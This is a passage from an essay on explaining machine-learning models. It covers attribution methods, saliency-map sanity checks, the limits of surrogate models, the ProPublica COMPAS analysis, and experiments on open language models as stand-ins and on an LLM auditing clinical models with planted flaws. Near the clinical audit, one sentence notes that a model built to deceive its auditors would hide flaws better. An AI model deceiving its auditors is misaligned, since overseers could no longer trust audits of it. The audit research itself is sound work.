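The baseline for the approved applicant is the applicant with neither feature. Along the line from the baseline to the approved applicant, both features equal $\alpha$ and the output is $\max(0, 4\alpha - 3)$, which stays at 0 until $\alpha$ reaches 3/4. The slope for each feature is 2 over the last quarter of the line, so each feature gets 1/2. These add up to 1, the difference between the two applicants' outputs.

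Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the correct total, but not that the total is divided sensibly among the features. If the baseline is a black image, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution of exactly 0, because $x_i - x'_i$ is 0. Integrated gradients would therefore give no credit to a bird's black wings, even if the classifier used them to identify the bird. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a variant called GradientSHAP, which averages the results over many baselines drawn from the data. This makes the attributions depend less on any single baseline, but the analyst still has to choose the data.

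### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM is a method for image classifiers with convolutional layers. Such a layer produces several grids of numbers, called feature maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and $y^c$ the network's score for class $c$. Grad-CAM averages the slopes of that score over the $Z$ positions in each map, uses the averages as weights, and adds up the weighted maps:

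$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heat map} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The last layer's grid is usually coarse, so a heat map may mark a bird's head without showing which part of it mattered. Replacing negative values with 0 also hides any region that counted against the class.

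Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. In its basic form, a unit's share depends on how much it contributed to each unit in the next layer:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the next layer, $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, and $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, including its constant. The relevance passed back equals the relevance received, provided that the constants also get a share. For networks with units like those in the lender's network, this basic rule gives the same attributions as multiplying each input by its gradient. Other versions modify the rule, for example to give more weight to positive contributions.

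These methods can distinguish two networks that make the same decisions. Suppose another network computes $\max(0, 3 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{record} - 4)$. It also outputs 1 for an applicant with both features and 0 for everyone else. The table gives the attributions for the approved applicant, with income first and record second.

| Method | Network with equal weights | Network with more weight on income |
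|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 2, 2 (constant −3) | 3, 2 (constant −4) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP both use the applicant with neither feature as the baseline. KernelSHAP runs the networks only on applicants who could exist, so it can't distinguish the networks. Integrated gradients also uses inputs such as 0.9 of an adequate income and 0.9 of a clean record. An engineer might want to know that one network weights income more heavily. But that difference doesn't affect any real applicant, so telling an applicant that her income counted for more than her record would be misleading.

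### Randomizing the weights

By 2018 there were many ways to draw heat maps for image classifiers. People often judged them by whether they highlighted the right object, which is a poor test because a program that just traces the edges in a photograph will also outline the object without using the classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether its saliency maps changed. The weights contain what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. They randomized all the weights, either at once or cumulatively from the output layer backwards, and in separate experiments randomized a single layer while the others kept their trained weights. In a related test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network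 trained on the correct labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a later review, recounts the failure of two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while passing gradients back through the network, which produces sharper pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM heat map. Both methods require full access to the network, but their maps turned out to be largely independent of its weights.

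The result was influential, but later work disputed how general it was. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and it passed the test because its maps looked different from those of a random network. Ordinary gradients also passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomized weights. It also cautions that the way researchers randomize the weights can affect the results.

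These findings are compatible with the original ones, since a method can ignore the weights on some images and respond to them on others. A failure is therefore evidence only about how a method behaves on a certain kind of image. A pass is even weaker evidence. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass easily, because it would draw a new map for every set of weights.

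Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cumulative version to a new image classifier designed to show which patches of an image contribute to the label. The maps changed substantially as the layers were randomized, though less by one measure of correlation than by another. The paper says the low similarity suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees." The test can't establish this, because it shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

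Other evaluations also have weaknesses. The 2019 TreeSHAP paper reports that the method did best overall on 21 measures of explanation quality, but the same team designed the measures. For most photographs, nobody knows what the correct map would be, and Schuster and Boge still raised this problem for deep networks in 2025. Tests with a known answer, like the pictures of digits and shapes, avoid the problem, but they only work for tasks simple enough that researchers can control what determines the label.

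### Reading an exact value

An exact Shapley value has no sampling error, but people can still misread it. Liu and colleagues discuss the function $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated and both average 0. For a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the output is −1, and the exact interventional value for $x_1$ is 0. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 still changes the output from −1 to −2, so it would be a mistake to read the 0 as meaning that $x_1$ makes no difference to this case. The value is 0 because half of the negative interaction with $x_2$ cancels the positive effect of $x_1$ on its own. Changing $x_1$ and rerunning the model shows how the output would respond.

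Wettenstein and colleagues note that some analysts train a tree ensemble as a surrogate for a more complex system, then use TreeSHAP to approximate the original system's attributions. The values are exact for the trees, but how close they are to the original system's values depends on how well the trees copy it, including on the unusual combinations of features that the calculation uses.

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) raises a more basic objection. In its example, TreeSHAP explains a predicted mortality rate of 4 as the sum 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, with one number for each of four features. The survey calls this a "black-box explanation" if the user gets nothing else, because she can't tell what the numbers mean or why it makes sense to add them. This objection seems fair for a patient, but less so for an analyst who knows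 the definition of a Shapley value. Even the analyst needs to know which version of TreeSHAP produced the numbers and, if it was the interventional one, which patients were in the background dataset.

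## Does what is true of the surrogate hold for the target?

An analyst who has studied a surrogate usually wants to report something about the target. To do that she needs an argument, which researchers rarely write out in full:

- **P1.** A person can read property Q off the surrogate g.
- **P2.** The surrogate g matches the target f within an error e on a set of inputs D.
- **P3.** A surrogate that matches f in this way shares Q with f.
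- **Conclusion.** The person knows that f has Q.

Some researchers come close to stating that what is true of the surrogate also holds for the target. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez quotes Bastani and colleagues, who reason that a good approximation mirrors the complex model's computation, so a data scientist can diagnose problems in the complex model by inspecting the simple one.

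Whether P1 holds depends on the reader. A statistician can find an interaction in a regression table that a patient can't understand, and the graduate students in Bastani's study did much better with a tree than with a rule list. Páez thinks only user studies can show when a tree has become too large to help the people it is for. Such studies are fairly rare. In a 2021 survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had tested them on users.

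An analyst who can run the target can settle P2 by measurement, so the dispute is about P3. Whether P3 holds depends on what Q is.

### Outputs

The easiest property to transfer is an output. If g's output for an applicant in D is 0.62 and e is 0.05, then f's output for that applicant is between 0.57 and 0.67. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, the analyst also knows the decision. If g's output were 0.52, f's could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.57, so the analyst wouldn't know the decision.

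This is safe, but only useful for applicants the analyst hasn't already run through the target. For those, she has to estimate e from the applicants she has run. If she picks 100 at random and the gap is below 0.05 for all of them, she can be 95% confident that it is 0.05 or more for at most about 3% of the population she sampled from. She can't conclude that the gap is never that large, or anything about applicants from a different population.

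### Effects of changing an input

People often want to know what would happen if something about their case changed. Let $x$ be an applicant's current details and $x'$ her details after the change. The surrogate's estimate of the effect is $g(x') - g(x)$, and its error is

$$[f(x') - f(x)] - [g(x') - g(x)] = [f(x') - g(x')] - [f(x) - g(x)]$$

If both inputs lie in D and the error at every point of D is between −e and e, the estimated change in f is wrong by at most 2e. With e at 0.05, a change that raises g by 0.30 raises f by between 0.20 and 0.40. A change that raises g by only 0.08 might lower f by up to 0.02.

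The error in an estimated effect can be as large as 2e. The equally weighted line for the two-feature lender misses every output by 1/4, so e is 1/4. The line's estimate for the effect of a clean record is 1/2, but the true effect is either 1 or 0, so the estimate is wrong by 1/2, or 2e, for every applicant.

A small average error doesn't guarantee a small error for each person. Suppose the average gap between f and g over 1,000 applicants is 0.001. The two could differ by 0.001 for everyone, or they could agree perfectly on 999 applicants and differ by 1 on the last. If that applicant has just cleared her record, g could predict that she'll get the loan when f refuses her. Agreement rates, F1 scores and $R^2$ are the usual evidence that a surrogate is good, but they summarize the match over many cases and don't limit the error for a particular person.

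Even a bound at every point doesn't control slopes. Take any smooth surrogate g of a single feature, and suppose the target is

$$f(x) = g(x) + e\,\sin\!\left(\frac{x}{e^2}\right)$$

The sine is never above 1 or below −1, so f and g never differ by more than e. Their slopes differ by

$$f'(x) - g'(x) = \frac{1}{e}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{e^2}\right)$$

which can be as large as 1/e. If e is 0.01, the slopes can differ by 100. If e is 0.001, they can differ by 1,000, so a closer match in outputs doesn't mean a closer match in slopes.

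Surrogates commonly match a model's predictions closely but differ from it in slope. A random forest, for example, averages many trees, so its output is flat between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one. If a forest predicts mathematics grades from Portuguese grades, a line with a slope of 0.77 might follow its predictions closely, even though the forest's own slope is 0 almost everywhere. The 0.77 is then a fair guide to how much the prediction changes when the Portuguese grade changes by several points, but not when it changes by a hundredth of a point.

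### Which features the target uses

A target uses a feature if changing only that feature changes the output for at least one input. The 2e bound can sometimes establish this. If two inputs in D differ only in income and g's outputs for them differ by more than 2e, f's outputs must differ too, so f uses income.

The difficulty is that D may not contain such a pair. Suppose a lender records three numbers for each applicant: her income according to her employer ($x_1$), her savings ($x_2$) and her income according to herself ($x_3$). Everyone in D has been honest, so $x_3$ always equals $x_1$. The target and the surrogate are

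$$f = x_1 + x_2 \qquad\qquad g = x_3 + x_2$$

The surrogate has an error of 0 on every input in D. A reader would conclude from it that the lender relies on what applicants state about their income and ignores their employers, when the lender does the opposite. An applicant who therefore exaggerated her income would raise g but not f. The 2e bound doesn't apply to her, because her exaggerated application is outside D.

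If the analyst can run the target on made-up cases, she can find the mistake by changing $x_3$ alone and seeing that the output of $f$ stays the same. But this is an intervention on the target, and she used the surrogate only to choose which feature to test.

Correlations are rarely perfect in practice. If stated income differed from the employer's figure for one applicant in twenty, a surrogate that used the employer's figure would match the target better, and a good fitting procedure would select it. But if the analyst doesn't have that figure, the surrogate will use whatever correlates with it.

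Páez notes that many surrogates with different features and weights are often equally accurate, and that nothing guarantees that any of them uses the same features as the target. He concludes that a surrogate's value can't come from structural resemblance. This seems right when fidelity is the only evidence, but an analyst who can intervene on the target can often rule out some of the surrogates.

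### Intermediate steps

A target's outputs alone never determine the steps that produced them. The three lending programs described earlier make the same decisions in different ways, so a surrogate that matches one matches the others equally well, and its fidelity can't be evidence for any one of the three over the others. This is true even if e is 0 and D contains every possible input.

Páez accepts this limit. He holds that surrogates carry no information about the algorithm a target runs, and that developers who want to change the algorithm need other tools. A well-known parallel from astronomy is the Ptolemaic and Copernican models, which Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues cite in *Learning from learning machines* (2021). Both models fitted the planets' movements with epicycles (circles whose centres move along other circles). In their time they predicted the planets' positions very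 well but gave little understanding of why the planets move as they do.

To learn the steps a program follows, an analyst needs evidence besides its outputs. Response time can sometimes help, since a program that stops as soon as it finds a low income might return a result faster for poor applicants. More often, she would need access to the program itself.

### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

The question of which features a target uses became a public controversy in the case of COMPAS. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They took 6,172 defendants and fitted a logistic regression, a linear model whose total converts to a probability, to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one as low risk or as medium or high. Because they fitted it to COMPAS's outputs, the regression is a surrogate for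 COMPAS, whether or not they thought of it that way. These are some of its coefficients:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.308 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 |
| New offence within two years after the score | 0.686 |
| Black | 0.477 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 |
| Female | 0.221 |

ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, controlling for the other features. The regression's coefficients reproduce that figure for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge and has no prior or later offences. His predicted chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, so the relative difference falls to 26%.

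The table does not show which features COMPAS uses. The coefficient for a new offence is larger than the one for race, but COMPAS can't have used an offence that hadn't happened yet, so that feature must be a proxy for other things that affect the score. Race could also be a proxy, and ProPublica itself reported that race is not one of the 137 questions on the COMPAS form.

Rudin accuses ProPublica of this mistake. In her view, the reporters built a linear model that depended on race and wrongly concluded that COMPAS does too. Whether this is fair depends on which of ProPublica's statements one reads. ProPublica's main article claimed that a statistical test had "isolated the effect of race".

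The phrase suggests that race plays a role inside COMPAS. But in its reply to the company's criticisms, ProPublica described the aim as finding "a possible relationship between race and receiving a high score" after controlling for other variables. That is a claim about COMPAS's outputs, and a regression is the right kind of evidence for it if the controls are good enough.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that they weren't. The company's documentation presents the violence score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and three subscales built from the questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues had no data for some subscales, so they tried to isolate age by assuming that the subscales can only raise a score. The lowest score at each age should then belong to someone with no criminal history, and if COMPAS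 were linear in age, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line.

Rudin and colleagues found that the general score falls with age, but less steeply at older ages. Each extra year lowers the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. If a regression models age wrongly, race can absorb part of the age effect, because race and age correlate in these data. Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the published table puts age into three bands. Bands allow for some nonlinearity, but they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike, so race could still absorb part of the age effect.

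Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict what remained of each score, with and without race as a feature. The table gives the typical error in points of raw score.

| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.463 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
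| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.461 | 0.447 |

For every model that used race, they had found another that was almost as accurate without it. They concluded that an accurate surrogate that depends on race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race, and they hypothesized that COMPAS depends on it weakly at most after accounting for age and criminal history.

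The first conclusion is sound, but the hypothesis has the same problem in reverse, because a surrogate without race can't show that the target ignores race or its proxies. Including race also reduced the error in all eight comparisons. The reductions look tiny, but a difference between groups has little effect on a typical error. If two equally large groups differed by 0.2 points for reasons the other features didn't capture, leaving out that difference would raise an error of 0.506 only to about 0.516. By Rudin and colleagues' own estimate, a young defendant's score falls by 0.2 points in three and a half years.

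Such a difference may not come from race itself. Rudin and colleagues had no answers to the questions about work and education, including one about how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. They expected these answers to correlate strongly with race. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

Northpointe, which also trades as equivant, replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description that left out transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign they had been right about age. The company also told them that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the relation between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer. Their earlier finding that COMPAS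 hardly depends on criminal history may therefore have been partly due to their use of charges.

Even the number of inputs is disputed. Rudin puts it at more than 130, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the 137 questions concern defendants' needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the questions.

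One of ProPublica's findings doesn't depend on a surrogate, because the reporters counted it from COMPAS's own scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Critics dispute the interpretation of these figures, not the counts. Rudin and colleagues point out that a model based only on age would be just as unfair by this measure, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

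Rudin and colleagues also mention a more careful way to use surrogates. Fisher and colleagues considered all the models of a given type that approximate COMPAS with low error, and looked for the ones that depend on race the most and the least. If even the least dependent model relied heavily on race, an analyst would know that every good surrogate of that type does too. She still wouldn't know whether COMPAS uses race or something that correlates with it, but her conclusion would no longer depend on which surrogate her software happened to return.

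### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin also argues more generally against explaining black boxes with surrogates. If an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. If it isn't completely faithful, it is wrong for some inputs, so people can't trust it. In her example, a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, so a tenth of the explanations are wrong. She infers that people can't trust the explanations, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

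The first half of the dilemma is most convincing for a lender that has a readable surrogate for its whole model. If the two always agree, the lender should use the surrogate instead. But the person who needs an explanation often doesn't choose the model. A defendant can't make a court replace COMPAS, and a perfect copy would be very useful to him because it would show how the score responds to each of his answers.

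The argument also doesn't apply to local surrogates, which can match the target perfectly in one region without making it unnecessary. A line that matches the target exactly for one applicant and others like her can't replace the target, because it gives wrong answers for everyone else. The lender could collect a separate line for every kind of applicant, but it would need the target to fit those lines, and the collection might be as hard to understand as the target.

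Each local surrogate covers very little of a model's behavior. Páez argues that people who only see how a model responds near individual cases collect piecemeal correlations that they can't generalize in any obvious way. He thinks they need a global surrogate to make sense of local explanations. If he is right, local surrogates, which escape Rudin's dilemma most easily, are not enough for understanding the whole model.

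The second half of the dilemma wrongly assumes that a surrogate's errors could be anywhere. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model for 90% of applicants, and 80% of applicants are salaried while the rest are self-employed. If the agreement is 99% among salaried applicants, it must be 54% among the self-employed, which is little better than a coin toss. The analyst can then use the surrogate only for salaried applicants. Engineers similarly use a simple formula only within the range where they know its error is acceptable. An analyst who can run the target can also check whether it agrees with the surrogate on the case she is explaining.

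This reply depends on the analyst knowing where the errors are. If the model is secret and the analyst has only a fixed set of old scores, there may be too few cases to locate them, in which case Rudin's worry still applies.

Her example is also too generous to surrogates, because it counts the 90% of cases in which the two models agree as correct explanations. Agreement in output doesn't make an explanation correct, as she argues herself when she describes a surrogate that uses race to match a model's predictions. The 90% figure is fair if an explanation only has to describe outputs, but an explanation of which features the target uses could be entirely wrong even if the two models agreed in every case.

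The final step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, is weaker. A hospital can have good evidence that a model is accurate without understanding it, and a bad explanation doesn't reduce that evidence. Rudin could answer that accuracy on past data isn't enough. She describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a network can fail when a hospital buys new equipment.

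But the same example counts against the claim that imperfect explanations are useless, because Rudin adds that researchers would have noticed the problem if they had used an interpretable model "or even an explainable model". Even an untrustworthy surrogate can help if it draws attention to the word "portable", because the researchers can then cover up the word and run the network again. The drawback, as she notes elsewhere, is that they now have two models to troubleshoot, and an odd result could come from either.

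### "Summaries of predictions"

Rudin would call these approximations "summaries of predictions" because they show how predictions relate to features and not how the model calculates them.

The new wording would prevent the worst misreadings. Her example of a bad explanation is "This model predicts you will be arrested because you are black", for a model that doesn't use race. If the same surrogate were presented as a summary, it would support only a statement such as "the model predicts arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones". A defendant could still object to that pattern, but he wouldn't wrongly believe that the model uses race. ProPublica's reply to the company comes close to this wording, and its article would have been harder to criticize if it had done the same.

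However, "summary" is too weak a word for some of what a surrogate can establish. Suppose an analyst has a bound on the surrogate's error at every point in D, and a loan applicant's details fall within D both as they are now and as they would be if she paid off a debt. The analyst can then tell her roughly how much paying it off would raise the lender's score. This goes beyond describing a trend in past predictions, because it predicts the target's output in a case the target may never have processed. The applicant may reasonably call it an explanation, but the bound doesn't show whether the lender's program weighed her debt the way the surrogate does.

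## Experiments that compare agreement in outputs with agreement in reasons

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and an experimenter can often detect this by changing an input. If deleting a sentence from a document reverses one model's answer and barely affects the other's, the models relied on different parts of the document. Several teams have used such changes to measure how well agreement in outputs predicts agreement in reasons.

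### Open language models in place of closed ones

Most methods for studying the inside of a language model need its weights. The companies behind the most widely used models keep these secret, and their interfaces return, at best, text and the probabilities of a few likely next words. Outside researchers therefore study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that their findings also hold for the closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this hope is justified.

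They compared eleven models: four from the Qwen 2.5 series, four from the Llama series, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces reveal no probabilities. The main test used BoolQ, a benchmark of short passages, each with a question to answer "true" or "false". For each of 3,270 prompts $x$, the team calculated every model's log-odds:

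$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

A positive value means the model favours "true", and a larger one means it is more confident. The team then deleted one sentence at a time from the instructions, the question and the passage, and recorded how much each of the 27,516 deletions changed the log-odds.

For each of the 55 pairs of models, the team calculated $r^2$, the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. It is 1 if a straight line converts one model's numbers exactly into the other's, so differences in scale don't lower it. The median $r^2$ was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the deletion effects, and the log-odds agreed better in all 55 pairs. The two most similar models, both Llamas with 70 billion parameters, had an $r^2$ of 0.956 for the log-odds and 0.826 for the deletion effects.

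Random variation doesn't explain the lower figure. Closed models give slightly different probabilities each time, but the team ran every model five times and found that this noise alone would still allow an $r^2$ of at least 0.913 for any pair. Some of the 0.451 is trivial, because deleting the question pushes almost any model away from its answer. To estimate this part, the team shuffled one model's deletion effects among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models had given the same answers. The median $r^2$ was then 0.175.

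The effects of deleting single words agreed much less, with a median of 0.168. Across all seven test settings, which covered four benchmarks, log-odds agreed better than deletion effects in 360 of 385 comparisons.

Unlike the surrogates described so far, the open models weren't fitted to the closed models' outputs, and a network with 14 billion parameters is no easier to read than the one it stands in for. The study therefore tests whether matching outputs imply matching reasons, not whether people can understand the stand-in. It also doesn't show how well a surrogate would do if it were fitted to the target's responses to deletions, as LIME's surrogates are.

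### Agreement on the answer

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is partly due to the way $r^2$ works. Suppose two models both have average log-odds of 5 when the correct answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false". Around those averages, their log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. If half the answers are "true", the $r^2$ over all prompts is

$$\left(\frac{25}{25 + 4}\right)^2 \approx 0.74$$

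although one model's confidence reveals nothing about the other's once the correct answer is known. When the team subtracts log-odds before and after a deletion, most of this shared difference between true and false prompts cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within groups of prompts.

| Prompts | Median $r^2$, log-odds | Median $r^2$, deletion effects |
|---|---|---|
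| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears among prompts with the same correct answer, and it reverses on prompts that both models got right, so models don't always agree more on outputs than on reasons. But agreement on the answer doesn't guarantee agreement on the reasons. In the last two rows, the models give the same answer to every prompt, yet the $r^2$ for deletion effects is only a little above 0.5.

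Output agreement was still useful for choosing a stand-in. Pairs of models with similar log-odds tended to have similar deletion effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs.

Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, but how well it worked depended on the prompt. In the third of prompts where Qwen's answer rested most strongly on one sentence of the passage, that sentence also mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time, and picking at random 29%. On the other prompts, the two models' most important sentences matched only 47% of the time.

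An auditor could use this ranking without access to GPT-4o, but it helps least with the closed model's mistakes. For the six models that the team ran through interfaces, when the target was wrong and Qwen was right, the two shared a top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third of the ranking.

Agreement can also depend on what the experimenter changes. On another benchmark, the log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an $r^2$ of 0.84. When the team rewrote the instructions instead of deleting sentences, the resulting changes in the two models' log-odds had an $r^2$ below 0.1.

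### Attention patterns

Language models of this kind use a mechanism called attention, which, at each position in the text, assigns weights to earlier positions and takes in information from them. People often take these weights to show which parts of the text the model uses, and take similar weights in two models as a sign that the models work the same way.

Average attention to each sentence was similar across the five open models whose internals the team recorded, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. But one model's attention predicted another's deletion effects with a median $r^2$ of about 0.005. An auditor who found that two models attended to the same sentences would therefore learn almost nothing about which deletions would make "true" more likely.

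That comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage, because attention weights are never negative, whereas deleting a sentence can shift the answer in either direction. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effects, average attention accounted for about 20% of the variation in their size, and about 14% for sentences in the passage. Attention therefore gives a modest indication of how much a sentence matters, but almost no indication of which answer it supports. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure both by deleting the sentence, without seeing its internals.

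### A clinical audit with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested surrogates that an auditor fitted to the target's outputs. They used records from the International Stroke Trial to train models that predict a patient's risk of death within six months and risk of death or dependency at six months from 25 facts about the patient. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network.

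Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each of these eight models by altering its log-odds. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom, by one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 27%. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. They therefore knew what was wrong with each copy, which is rarely possible with a real model.

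The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It could not see the models' internals and didn't know which ones had flaws. It wrote code to send a model data for made-up patients, received the log-odds, and produced a surrogate and a list of problems. Its surrogate was a sum of linear terms, hinge functions and products of two features. For comparison, an analyst's surrogate used a fixed set of 42 terms, with curves for age, blood pressure and delay. A program fitted it to the model's outputs for the training patients.

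On later patients from the same trial, the language model's surrogates missed the target's log-odds by 0.126 on average, and the analyst's surrogates missed them by 0.186. For a patient whose risk is 50%, these errors are about 3 and 5 percentage points. Both sets of surrogates did worst on neural networks, with errors of 0.269 and 0.302. For the two unflawed networks, seeing the weights raised the language model's $R^2$ only from 0.947 to 0.951.

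The language model's surrogates were more faithful to the outputs but harder to read, with a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take in such a description at a glance. The analyst's surrogate was shorter, but it included only two products of features, so it could not exactly represent a flaw that affected only patients with some other combination of features. Its $R^2$ was still at least 0.904 for every model.

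The language model audited each flawed copy three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits.

| Planted flaw | Language model | Purpose-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated subgroup | 8 of 8 copies | 8 of 8 copies |
| Reversed risk factor | 7 of 8 copies | 8 of 8 copies |
| Implausible jump | 8 of 8 copies | 8 of 8 copies |

All three misses involved the smallest of the planted reversals, in which a logistic regression treated visuospatial disorder (difficulty in perceiving where things are) as lowering the risk of death. The surrogate had probably copied this flaw. The reversal changed the predictions for 18% of patients by 0.58, so a surrogate that left it out would have been wrong by about 0.10 on average. The average error across all eight logistic regressions was only 0.010, so the average error for any one of them could be at most about 0.08. If the surrogate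 did copy the flaw, the auditor had an accurate copy and failed to notice that one of its terms made no medical sense.

It also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check on the audited model, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small jumps, and 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 audits that found it, so a doctor who checked only the first item for each flawed model would have done well. But audits of the unflawed models also produced lists, and the first item passed the check in only 6 of those 24 audits.

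The audit also shows that an accurate description of a model may reveal little about patients. The language model listed 601 relationships from the unflawed models that are not established medical knowledge. Only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

The planted flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so an unannounced flaw might be harder to find. Flaws in a model designed to deceive its auditors would be even harder to find. Because Liu and Yang added the flaws to the log-odds, the experiment tests whether queries can reveal what a model does, not how it calculates its answer.

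### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate that matches the target on later patients from the same trial may not match it on very different patients. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with simplified versions of small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified only one part of each network, so the original and simplified versions shared most of their weights.

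The original networks were trained to complete strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network has to find the most recent one still open, even if many others have opened and closed since. The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine each network's attention. One method kept only the few directions in which these numbers varied most across 1,000 training strings. Another grouped similar numbers into clusters and replaced each number with the centre of its cluster.

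A simplified version with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. An engineer who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do. The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar patterns, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for new ones.

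Another simplification, which made the network put all its attention on the single position with the highest score, had the opposite effect. The simplified network matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, so an engineer who relied on it would have been too optimistic about the original.

A similar gap appeared in larger networks trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was widest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the unfamiliar languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reduce a surrogate's agreement with the original model.

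*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that a feature can account for little of the variation inside a network and still determine some of its answers. In one experiment, a network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its internal numbers varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was no better than chance on the hard one. It beat chance on the hard feature only when they kept at least four directions.

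These experiments used small networks, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a current language model. They still show that a match on the training data can be misleading, even when the surrogate contains most of the target's own weights, so an analyst should measure fidelity on the inputs she wants to draw conclusions about.

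### Explainers that disagree about one prediction

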